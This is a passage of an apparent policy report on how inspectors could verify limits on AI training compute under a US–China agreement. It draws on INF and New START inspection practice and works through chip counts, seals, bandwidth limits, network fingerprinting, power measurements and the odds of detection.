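| Power capacity | 130 megawatts for the computers, 165 for the whole site | A fairly good estimate |
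| Internal network | 400 gigabits per second for each accelerator, with a cabling plan | Almost nothing |
| External network | 4,000 gigabits per second over two fiber routes | Perhaps the routes, but not the traffic |
| Movements | Notice 48 hours before chips arrive or leave, with serial numbers and the site at the other end | Trucks, but not what is in them |

The two network entries have no equivalent in the missile treaties. They would show inspectors whether the chips could train one large model together and whether the operator could link this cluster to another.

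Chip movements would create far more paperwork than missiles did. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year, this site alone would send out 5,000 chips and take in 5,000 replacements. New START produced about 2,000 notices a year for two nuclear arsenals. The operator would have to report chips in batches, in a form that computers on both sides could compare automatically. Otherwise inspectors might learn to ignore small errors, and a careful cheater would hide diverted chips among them.

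Companies would worry about giving a rival government this much detail. New START allowed each side to publish the other's overall totals, but not its site coordinates, diagrams or unique identifiers unless both agreed. The same rule could keep a cluster declaration from the public and competing companies, but the other government would still see it.

Inspectors couldn't read 100,000 serial numbers in a day, but they could check a random sample. If a share f of the listed chips is missing from the racks, the chance that a sample of n chips will include at least one of them is

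1 − (1 − f)^n

If the operator has secretly moved 1,000 of its chips elsewhere, f is 1%, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000. Because randomly chosen chips are scattered through the halls, the inspectors would have to open about 2,700 of the 12,500 servers, which is probably too disruptive for a working cluster. The operator's software could report the serial numbers instead, but the inspectors would then have to trust that software.

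A check that reliably detects when 1,000 chips are missing would be good enough for some compute limits but not for others. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to perform 10^24.

Inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and check that each chip in them is on the list. Looking only for listed chips would reveal any that had been removed, but not chips that the operator never declared.

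### What outsiders can already estimate

Each side would begin with some knowledge of the other's large data centers, because satellites can already find them. Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units and compare the result with permits and company announcements. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of power capacity for its computers.

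Estimating computation from power is harder. If each accelerator and its share of the server draws 1.3 kilowatts, as in the sample declaration, 946 megawatts could run about 730,000 H100s. If the chips were instead a newer model that is twice as fast but draws 50 percent more power, the site could run only 485,000 of them, but they would do the work of 970,000 H100s. Two analysts who agreed about the power could therefore disagree by a third about the computation. Both estimates would also be too high if some of the halls were still empty.

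Outside estimates are thus useful for catching large lies. If China declared 10,000 accelerators at a site with 165 megawatts of cooling, American analysts would notice. They probably would not notice 10,000 extra chips at a site that had declared 100,000, because the extra power, about a tenth of the total, could easily be within their margin of error. An electricity meter at the site would be a better check, if inspectors could install their own or make sure that nobody had altered the host's.

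These estimates may also be better for American sites than for Chinese ones, since American companies leave more public records, such as permits, court filings and investor statements. China could easily check much of the American declaration against these records, while the United States would depend more on satellites and visits.

### Hiding a cluster and hiding a missile plant

Undeclared sites are the main weakness of any system built on declarations. A secret cluster is in some ways easier to hide than a secret missile force. A new missile needs flight tests, which INF banned and which the other side could watch for from outside the country, while a cluster needs no test range. A missile force also has to stay hidden for as long as it is meant to be useful, but a cluster may have to run for only a few months before its owner can copy the model weights and empty the building.

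The sample cluster's power use would make it easier to detect. It would use as much electricity as well over 100,000 American homes and give off nearly all of it as heat. To hide this, an owner could put the cluster beside an aluminum smelter or inside an ordinary-looking data center, and a government could alter the power records. But many people would have to build, supply and run the cluster, and some of them might reveal it.

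Small clusters are much less conspicuous. One with 1,000 H100s needs less than two megawatts, which a factory or a large hospital might also use. A cheater could spread 100,000 chips over 100 such sites, but would have to keep all of them hidden. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the other side would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^100). If the chance for each site were 1%, the overall chance would be 63%. These figures are probably too high, because one security service might protect all the sites equally well, and an outsider who came across one could take it for an ordinary business.

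A rule on location like INF's, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also contains, would help because evidence of chips at an undeclared site would be enough to show a violation, whatever they had been computing. But Lajoie stressed that INF was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime, and its inspectors had no right to inspect a suspicious building that was not on the list. An AI agreement with the same restriction would leave the search for hidden clusters to satellites, informants and spies.

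### Tracing chips from the factory

Factory records offer a way to look for undeclared sites without knowing where they are. Only a few companies in the world can make advanced accelerators, and they keep records of what they produce and ship. Inspectors could compare those records with the declarations:

missing chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips − declared stock

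Suppose one side starts with 3 million accelerators, then makes or imports 1 million, exports 200,000 and scraps 50,000. It should have 3.75 million. If it declares 3.71 million, 40,000 are missing. Some may be missing because of record-keeping errors, and others may be lawfully owned in clusters too small to declare. But if all 40,000 were in one secret project, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks at 40% utilization. An error of 1% in a country's chip count, which most businesses would accept in their own records, could therefore hide a very large training run.

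Every chip factory throws away some defective chips, so a government that controlled one could also understate its production by exaggerating how many were defective. If a factory made a million chips in a year and reported that 60% of them worked when 63% did, it would have 30,000 unrecorded working chips. Inspectors could look for this by counting the high-bandwidth memory stacks the factory bought from other companies, since only a few manufacturers make them. Each model of accelerator uses a fixed number of stacks, so a factory that bought more than its reported output needed would have to explain where the extra ones went.

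The two countries would rely on different records. Many American accelerators are made in Taiwan, whose government would not be a party to the treaty. Chinese factories supply a growing share of China's chips, and the Chinese government controls those factories' records. The United States would probably want inspectors at the factories before it trusted their production figures.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows exactly how many chips China has at the start. Smugglers have brought accelerators into the country in breach of American export controls, and those chips are recorded as sales to somebody else or disappear from the records after a resale. Their owners would have good reason not to declare them, since doing so would mean admitting how they got them. The two governments could offer an amnesty for chips listed in the first declaration, although the US government might find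 it hard to forgive breaches of its own export rules. Records should be more reliable for chips made after the agreement, and older chips will matter less as they wear out or become obsolete. But that could take years, and a secret project may be most tempting in the first years of the agreement.

Distributed training makes the missing chips more dangerous, because chips at separate sites can train one model together. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so two hidden sites joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second link would need 160 seconds to exchange a full set of updates. If they did this after every ten-second training step, the chips would spend 94% of their time waiting. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps would cut that to 3%, although the model may learn somewhat less from each step. Traffic between the sites would then average about three gigabits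 per second, which would not stand out on an ordinary commercial network.

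## Stationing inspectors at the gate

A declaration that is accurate when inspectors check it can be wrong a week later. The INF Treaty addressed this with portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna, where resident inspectors watched the exits day and night. Neither superpower had agreed to such monitoring of an arms factory before, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of Harahan's official history.

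### Telling two missiles apart at Votkinsk

Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Its plant had assembled the SS-20, which INF banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that INF allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another part of the history, explains that the two missiles had similar-looking first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 meters long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 meters long. Inspectors had to detect that 20-centimeter difference inside a closed railcar.

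The treaty let each side post up to 30 inspectors, who could examine shipments and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. It also made the plant easier to watch by requiring every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile to leave through one portal, with a single road and a single rail line no more than 50 meters apart. The plant could have at most two other exits, and aircraft could land inside only in an emergency.

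A railcar leaving Votkinsk went through up to six steps:

1. Soviet escorts told the inspectors that a large shipment was coming, and whether it held a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as an SS-20 or its longest stage.
2. Inspectors measured the car by hand, working in pairs, while the escorts watched and certified the figures.
3. Infrared sensors beside the track profiled the car to record its dimensions. A car too small to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage could leave at once.
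4. The treaty allowed inspectors to weigh the car as well, although the United States chose not to install scales at Votkinsk.
5. If the Soviets had declared a missile, a cable pulled the car through CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage inside its canister.
6. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could pick a canister and have the Soviets open its front end. The missile stayed inside while the inspectors checked its stages.

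If the Soviets said a large car held no missile, the inspectors could look inside, and the Soviets had to prove that any big container in it was harmless.

Opening canisters would have been a weak check on its own. Suppose the plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and five of them were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. Eight random openings would have a 60% chance of finding at least one. With only one SS-20, the chance would be 16%. CargoScan could check all 50, and the US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without it. But a dispute over how to operate the machine delayed its use until the end of March 1990. Until then, inspectors had relied for almost 21 months on measurements and the occasional opened canister.

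### The parallel routine at Magna

Soviet inspectors started work at the Magna plant on 5 July 1988. The United States had included the plant for reciprocity. Its owner, the Hercules Corporation, no longer made Pershing II motors there but still produced other rocket motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Hercules built a two-mile fence around the 185-acre site, and the Soviets patrolled the fence on foot at random times. It was nine feet high and made of two layers of chain link.

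The inspectors watched every vehicle that left, but they inspected a load only if it was at least as big as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. This spared them from examining most vehicles closely. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the minimum length to 3.25 meters.

At first the Soviets used only their eyes, a measuring tape and a fixed measuring rod. They later added cameras, traffic lights and gate switches, but chose not to install an X-ray machine. They had less need of one, because the United States wasn't assembling a permitted missile that resembled the Pershing II.

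### Staff, housing and cost

The first American team at Votkinsk had 24 members. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes four-person shifts, each with a duty officer and three inspectors, that watched the portal around the clock and patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. Keeping four people on duty at all times takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 full-time staff, not counting the work of cooking, translating and repairing sensors.

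Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 and supplied up to 23 of the 30 American residents, including engineers, electronic technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Military officers and treaty specialists ran the site and dealt with the Soviets.

Each host built permanent housing, and the side that sent the inspectors paid for it. The Soviet inspectors lived in a $1.6 million complex in West Jordan, Utah, with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans had three dormitories, an office building and a sauna in a 2.5-acre compound beside the Votkinsk plant. They had to bring in all their furniture and equipment, and in January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten cargo loads to the nearest large city, where it was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. A nurse who worked at Votkinsk from 1991 recalled that residents had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the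 compound, and that their hosts refused about half the time.

Watching one factory on each side took a lot of effort, but 30 people and a few million dollars would be a small expense compared with the billions that a large AI data center costs. An AI agreement would be less likely to run short of money than of people who understood the equipment and were willing to live under escort.

### Why START I kept the monitors and New START dropped them

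START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, required inspectors at Votkinsk to count permitted missiles, whereas INF inspectors had looked for a banned one. The treaty limited missiles that could move by road or rail, and the United States wasn't sure how many the Soviet Union had. Monitors at the gate could count every missile, which was hard to do by satellite. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, explains that satellites couldn't watch the factories all the time and had trouble telling which vehicles carried missiles.

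The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START I, shows how detailed the routine had become. Escorts had to announce a large shipment at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. The monitors read the unique identifier on each mobile missile's canister. When a railcar had to leave through the gate to turn around, two monitors went with it until it came back, and nobody could unload it on the way.

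The annex left out INF's right to X-ray declared missiles. It allowed imaging only when the host side chose that method to show that a container did not hold one.

START I also permitted more equipment. The State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists infrared beams, video cameras and sensors buried in the road. The Soviet side could run sensor cable along the fence to show where someone had broken through. The American list included devices to authenticate data, so monitors could trust the pictures from their own cameras.

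The START I monitors arrived at Votkinsk in January 1995 and worked alongside the INF operation until INF inspections ended in 2001. Staff served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the American operation. A second American post, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, lasted only until May 1995. Russia's right to monitor a missile plant at Promontory, Utah, lapsed in 2001, a year after the United States announced that production there had ended.

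American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired, after more than 21 years at the gate. New START relied on the 48-hour notices and the identifiers instead.

Supporters of the new treaty argued that the danger had faded. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union built dozens of these missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 Russia was adding six or seven. The United States also had 15 years of START I records. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes Linton Brooks, who negotiated START I, as saying that the old fear of large numbers of spare missiles had "proven not to be a genuine worry". Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed out in her speech *New START Treaty* (2010) that the Bush administration had already dropped the Votkinsk monitors from the negotiations.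 She considered the notices and identifiers sufficient.

Critics replied that the United States would lose its only exact count of new mobile missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), by a group of the treaty's opponents, argued that data exchanges don't verify anything, because a cheater would leave out whatever it wanted to hide. Russia also supplied the missiles' identification numbers, so the United States couldn't be sure that no two missiles shared one. Even the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation conceded that American intelligence agencies would probably have liked to keep the monitors.

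Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the supporters' case depended on slow production and a long record of inspections, and a new AI agreement would have neither. Factories make accelerators by the million, and neither government knows exactly how many the other has. A US–China agreement would start in roughly the position that led the START I negotiators to want monitors.

### What could leave a training cluster

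A missile plant makes a bulky product that leaves by road or rail. A training cluster takes in chips, data and electricity, and its outputs include broken chips, answers to users and sometimes model weights. Chips move through the loading dock, where inspectors could use much of the Votkinsk routine. Data and weights mostly move through the network link, where inspectors would have no physical object to weigh or measure.

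An SS-20 missile also had to leave the Votkinsk plant before the Soviet army could use it, so the Americans could accept not knowing what went on inside. By contrast, a company can train an AI model and use it in the same building. The model could design a better successor or find flaws in another country's software, and its owner might need to send out only a few pages of results. Inspectors could therefore miss this work even if they watched every exit perfectly.

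Inspectors at the gate would still be useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep model weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. A model that can't leave is easier to keep track of than one with copies in 20 places. But the inspecting side would then need some evidence about what the chips were doing, which the inspectors at Votkinsk didn't need.

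### Counting chips at the loading dock

The sample cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send out about 100 failed chips a week and take in as many replacements. A team the size of the one at Magna could probably handle that. The operator would announce each shipment in advance. Inspectors would open the crates, read the serial numbers and update a running total:

chips inside = last confirmed count + arrivals − departures

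Inspectors at a data center would have to watch arrivals as closely as departures. INF inspectors at Votkinsk checked only what left the plant, because the plant assembled the missiles itself. Data centers get their accelerators from elsewhere, so an operator could cheat by bringing in undeclared chips as well as by sneaking out declared ones.

An X-ray machine would help here too. If the operator declared a crate of eight-chip servers, a scan could show whether it held extra boards. Baggage and cargo scanners are already sold commercially, and the tally needs no new technology.

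Gate inspections would be harder at a data center than at Votkinsk because chips and drives are much smaller than missiles. The threshold at Magna let inspectors ignore almost anything shorter than three meters. A complete server is heavy enough to notice, but one accelerator fits in a backpack, so inspectors would have to search bags at staff entrances as well as trucks. A storage drive the size of a thumb can hold the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model. The two sides could agree that no drive would leave the site intact and that the operator would shred old ones in front of an inspector.

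Sealed racks would make smuggling harder. After counting the chips in a rack, inspectors would close it with a numbered seal that nobody could remove and replace without leaving a trace. They could then check the seal without opening the servers. With four servers to a rack, the sample cluster would have 3,125 racks of 32 chips each. If an operator emptied 31 of them to divert about 1,000 chips, inspectors who checked 300 seals at random would have roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one broken.

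Repairs would complicate the use of seals on racks. With 5,000 failures a year, technicians would have to open a rack about 14 times a day, and someone from the inspecting side would have to watch and reseal it each time. Resident inspectors could do that, whereas a team that visited a few times a year would find hundreds of seals broken for ordinary repairs. But resident inspectors would have to work inside the computer halls, and the Votkinsk arrangement kept inspectors out of the plant.

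Nuclear inspectors have used seals and tamper-evident cameras for decades, so this part of the system could start soon. Enclosures that actively resist tampering are less ready, and Baker and colleagues list designing them for servers among the unsolved problems. They also recommend inspecting data centers during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities to look for hidden rooms and pipes. At a data center, inspectors would look for hidden rooms and for cables that bypass the monitored link, such as a buried optical fiber that a patrol along the fence would miss.

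Tallies and seals would show how many chips a site has and whether they are still there. They would miss chips that never came through the dock, and they would not show what the counted chips are computing.

### Limiting the network link

A limit on external bandwidth is the closest equivalent to the old size threshold, because it leaves the data center's connection with too little capacity to carry what the agreement restricts. The main difficulty is leaving enough bandwidth for permitted traffic.

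Suppose each accelerator in the sample cluster produces 1,000 tokens a second for users. A token is a piece of text about four characters long, or four bytes. All 100,000 chips together would then need to send

100,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 3.2 gigabits per second

The sample cluster's link can carry 4,000, so the operator could give up more than 99.9% of that capacity and still serve text to everyone. Images and video would need much more capacity. The table shows how long it would take to transfer two terabytes of weights out at different speeds.

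| Link | Speed | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site, as declared | 4,000 gigabits per second | 4 seconds |
| The whole site, with just enough for text | 3.2 gigabits per second | 83 minutes |
| One group of 128 chips, with just enough for text | 4 megabits per second | 45 days |

A bandwidth limit on the whole site is therefore a poor way to keep model weights from leaving. The operator could copy a model out in less than an hour and a half, and the traffic would look like normal service. The limit isn't much better at stopping two sites from training a model together, since about three gigabits per second could be enough for that.

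The limit is much stronger when applied around small groups of chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's design, which has 128 chips in each group. If groups needed 45 days to exchange one full set of updates, they could hardly train a large model together. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut the wait to 11 hours, but chips normally exchange updates every few seconds.

A single group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 40% utilization, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months and 10^26 FLOP in about 62 years. Bandwidth limits would therefore help enforce a high limit on training runs, but not the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would do even less to restrict further training of existing models, since one group could reach the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP in just over three weeks.

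Scher and Thiergart think operators could set up these groups with small changes to existing technology. Dividing a site this way would also restrict honest users. The site couldn't do large-scale training even when it was permitted, and the operator would have trouble serving any model too big for one group.

### Tapping the network link

Inspectors could also record what passes through the link. The most developed design for this is the "Secure Gateway Device" in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit where the data center connects to the outside world and use passive and active taps. A passive tap on an optical fiber diverts a little of the light to a recorder, while an active tap sits in the data's path and passes it on.

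The inspecting side shouldn't get to read all this traffic, which would include users' private messages and company secrets. The device could instead keep fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a block of data, and changing even one character of the block produces a different number. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The device fingerprints every block of data that enters or leaves.
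2. The operator keeps the original data and declares which program produced each output.
3. The inspecting side picks some blocks at random, and the operator supplies the originals to a computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer checks the originals against the fingerprints, runs the declared program again on the same inputs and compares the results.

Fingerprints also save space. A link of 4,000 gigabits per second running at full capacity for a year would carry about 16 million terabytes. With a 32-byte fingerprint for each megabyte, the device would need to store about 500 terabytes. The operator would still have to keep the originals until the inspecting side had chosen its samples.

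This check could catch an operator that claimed to be serving one model while using another, or that sent out weights labelled as answers to users. Disguised leaks would be harder to catch, because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and an operator could hide data in those choices. By hiding a tenth of a bit in each token, the operator of the sample cluster could leak two terabytes in under three weeks. Running the program again would expose this only if an honest run always gave the same answer, but small differences in how chips round numbers can change the output. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences.

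A tap on the outside link also can't detect work that stays inside the data center. Baker and colleagues discuss taps between racks, servers or individual chips, which could reveal an undeclared training run in progress. But the strongest version would need access to connections that chipmakers keep proprietary or build into the same package as the accelerator, so chipmakers would have to redesign that hardware. The taps would also be useless if the operator encrypted the data and kept the key.

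In 2026 the gateway was still a schematic design. Network engineers have used ordinary taps for years, so the remaining problems are how to build the trusted computer, how to compare the results, and how to keep either side from secretly altering the device.

### Measuring power

Of these methods, only power readings could reveal work inside the cluster without looking at its data. Every operation uses energy, and a sensor on a cable doesn't depend on what the operator's software reports. Several studies of the idea came out in the fall of 2026.

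The least intrusive option is a meter on the electricity supply to the whole facility. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute, then all pause to exchange updates, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving users produces no such rhythm because their requests arrive at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an outside verifier could look for this pattern, using the example of a training run whose power cycle repeats 0.9 times a second.

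According to the paper, the equipment that delivers power to the chips may smooth out a narrow band of frequencies. If the training rhythm falls within that band, the signal disappears while everything else looks normal. An operator could try to arrange this on purpose, or could run useless calculations during the pauses, although that would waste electricity. False alarms are also possible, since other programs may run in regular cycles.

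Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a GPU's power cable with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around the cable. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The step in which the program updates the model's weights made training especially easy to recognize.

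That is an impressive result for a sensor with no access to the data, but none of the programs were disguised. A 3% error rate would mislabel about 375 of the sample cluster's 12,500 servers in a single round of readings. Inspectors could deal with random errors by repeating the measurement, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Repetition wouldn't help against an operator that had found a reliable disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also tested four ways of making training look like serving, recording another 680 traces. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a closely related problem with measurements from an Nvidia H200, including some of bursts of training hidden within declared serving.

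Instead of identifying the workload, inspectors could use power to limit how much hidden work was possible:

energy left for hidden work = energy measured − least energy the declared work needed

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit of this kind but leaves open how tight the limit can be when the operator is trying to cheat. An operator could overstate the energy its declared work uses and put the difference toward other work. Inspectors would therefore need to calculate the least energy the declared work could have used, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

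If the inspectors could account for all but 5% of the sample cluster's 130 megawatts, the remaining 6.5 megawatts could run 5,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in six days, 10^25 in about two months and 10^26 in 19 months. A power check with that margin of error would give useful warning under a limit of 10^26 but almost none under a limit of 10^24.

More sensors would narrow the margin. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors small might require one sensor per accelerator, or 100,000 at this site and millions across a country. One per rack would require only 3,125 sensors, but each would combine the readings of 32 chips, making it easier for a cheater to hide a few busy chips among the rest.

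## Short-notice visits and their quotas

Sensors and resident inspectors help only at sites where the host has agreed to have them, which under INF meant one plant on each side. The missile treaties relied on short-notice inspections for nearly all the other declared sites. A government that can't predict which site inspectors will choose next has to keep every site compliant, so a few visits a year can affect behavior at dozens of sites.

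### How INF visits worked

INF gave each side 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185

The quota was highest while the two sides were still destroying missiles. After May 1991 neither side had any declared missiles left, and inspectors used the visits to check that none had come back. They could go to any listed site, open or closed, except former missile factories, according to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history.

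Each side made all 60 of the visits it was allowed in the first three years. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 105 visits by each side as of June 1994, all the treaty had allowed by then.

The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not say which site it would inspect. The team leader named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. A team that landed in Moscow could ask to inspect any of 72 bases and depots, so both sides set aside aircraft to transport them.

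The ten inspectors, at least two of whom spoke the host's language, could spend 24 hours at the site. The escorts could agree to eight more hours, but Harahan found that no team stayed longer than 24 hours in the first three years. The inspectors carried tape measures, scales, flashlights, tamper-indicating seals and two Polaroid cameras, though only the escorts could take the pictures.

The Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases to house the permitted SS-25, so inspectors there had to tell the two missiles apart, as they did at Votkinsk. They had no X-ray machine at these bases, so they measured neutrons, particles that nuclear warheads give off. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their neutron patterns differed. A special American team had measured both types in the summer of 1989 to provide a benchmark. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more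 than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same history. Even when every reading matched, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

This combination of a quick test on every missile and a thorough check on one could suit data centers, which have far too many chips for inspectors to examine each one closely.

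### A New START visit from notice to report

New START divided its 18 annual visits into ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight "Type Two" inspections at other sites. It gave inspectors more time to inspect than INF had, but also gave the host longer to bring them to the site.

| | INF | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team lands | 16 hours | 32 hours |
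| Time from landing to naming the site | 4 to 24 hours | Up to 4 hours |
| Time for the host to deliver the team | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest team | 10 | 10 |
| Time at the site | 24 hours | Usually 24 hours, plus however long the warhead count takes |

Suppose American inspectors wanted to check a Russian base with missiles in silos. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the procedure for such a visit:

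1. The United States gives notice, and the team flies to one of two agreed airports. Russian escorts examine its equipment there.
2. The team leader names the base in writing. The escorts reply with the number of deployed missiles present. If more than half are away, the leader can choose another base or go home without using up a visit.
3. Within an hour of the naming, the base freezes. No missile may leave, nor any closed vehicle big enough to hold one. Silo doors stay shut, and crews may not start adding or removing warheads.
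4. The team reaches the base and receives a briefing of up to an hour. The Russians declare how many warheads each deployed missile carries and hand over a site diagram.
5. The leader picks one missile for a warhead count and, if the base has any, one silo that the Russians say is empty. The freeze then ends for everything else the leader could have picked.
6. At the silo, inspectors confirm its coordinates with a satellite receiver. They watch its rim from no more than 50 meters away while a crew removes the missile's front section, and they keep the vehicle that carries it in sight.
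7. The crew prepares the front section in a closed room. The inspectors have already checked that the room holds no other warheads, and they watch or seal its exits. Each inspector then has 15 minutes to count the warheads, which are under covers, from no more than five meters away.
8. The team looks into the empty silo and visits the maintenance building, where it reads the identifiers on spare missiles.
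9. The two sides complete a report, with photographs of anything the escorts couldn't explain. The inspectors leave Russia within 24 hours of returning to the airport, unless they go straight to another site.

The Russians have to declare the number of warheads on every missile at the base before they learn which one the inspectors will choose. Counting the warheads on a single missile therefore tests the whole declaration, because any false figure might be the one the inspectors check.

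Type Two visits covered depots, repair plants, test ranges and training sites. Inspectors read the identifiers on spare missiles and confirmed that canisters declared empty were empty, but they did not count warheads on missiles. They could also revisit closed sites or confirm that the host had properly destroyed scrapped weapons. A side that was scrapping solid-fueled missiles had to collect them at the destruction site twice a year, so that inspectors could see at least half of the year's total in two visits. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would make equivalent visits to chip warehouses, to repair shops, and to data centers that their owners said they had shut down.

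Each side made all 18 of its visits in 2011, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012) shows that the United States had made 14 visits and Russia 12 by 18 October 2012, when more than three months of the treaty year remained.

### Why 18 visits could replace 28

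START I allowed 28 short-notice visits a year. Fifteen were for checking declared numbers or looking for secret missile assembly at an agreed list of sites, ten were for counting warheads, and three were for returning to closed sites, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a guide to START I.

Supporters of New START gave two reasons why 18 inspections a year would be enough. A Type One visit checked both the declared numbers and the warheads, which had required two separate visits under START I. The number of sites had also halved, from about 70 across four former Soviet countries to 35 in Russia, as the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *Verification of New START* (2010).

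Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, said that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per site as START I. That is true only if each Type One visit counts as two:

| | Visits per site per year |
|---|---|
| START I | 28 / 70 = 0.40 |
| New START, counting actual visits | 18 / 35 = 0.51 |
| New START, counting each Type One visit twice | 28 / 35 = 0.80 |

Mullen's count fairly measures how much inspectors learned, but it overstates how often they could surprise the other side, because a combined visit goes to only one base when two separate visits could go to two. Even so, the number of actual visits per site rose by more than a quarter.

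Inspectors also learned more from each warhead count under New START. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, and inspectors checked only that a missile didn't carry more than that. Under these rules, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START inspectors compared the number of warheads on a missile with the number declared for that particular missile.

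For an AI agreement, the ratio of visits to sites probably matters more than the number of visits. Companies keep building data centers, so a fixed quota would cover a shrinking share of them each year. Negotiators could instead set the quota as a percentage of each side's declared sites.

### The odds of catching a breach

Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks, told the Senate that the visits would help deter cheating because each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

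Critics thought ten warhead counts a year were too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a reply from Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles. A single random count would miss them 90% of the time, but ten counts would all miss only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The first year's visits would therefore have about a two-thirds chance of finding the extra warheads, and later visits would raise that chance.

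Oelrich's argument works well for missiles because extra warheads matter only in large numbers and have to stay on the missiles to be useful. A small violation does little harm if inspectors miss it, and they can find a large one the next year. But a single forbidden AI training run at one site could be enough to matter, and it might be over in a few weeks.

Suppose each side has 20 declared clusters and the other may visit ten of them a year, which is about the same coverage as New START's 18 visits to 35 sites. One cluster is breaking the limit, and the inspectors have no idea which. If the breach lasts all year, the chance that they visit that cluster is

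10/20 = 50%

If the breach lasts 90 days, the visit also has to fall within those days:

10/20 × 90/365 = 12%

In the toy model of deterrence from the start of the report, a 12% chance of detection is a weak deterrent, because it stops a state from cheating only if the state would gain less than about a seventh of what it would lose by being caught.

Adding visits would raise the chance of detection only slowly. If inspectors chose each site and date at random, they would need about 186 visits a year for a 90% chance of catching the 90-day breach, about as many as INF allowed in 13 years. Visiting every cluster once every 90 days would take only 81 visits a year, but the host would soon learn the schedule and could plan around it.

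Good intelligence would help more. If satellite images or an informant narrowed the search to five clusters, and the breach was at one of them, inspectors could visit each twice. That would raise the chance of catching the 90-day breach from 12% to 43%. New START also let inspectors visit some sites twice in a year.

Reaching the right cluster is only half the task, because inspectors can't examine every chip in it. Suppose the operator has altered 1% of the accelerators, perhaps by changing their firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) so that they report less work than they do. If examining a chip always reveals the change, the odds are the same as for missing chips, and a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the operator has altered only 0.1% of them, the chance falls to

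1 − 0.999^300 = 26%

In the sample cluster of 100,000 accelerators, those shares are 1,000 chips and 100 chips. Even 100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, and the inspectors would probably miss them.

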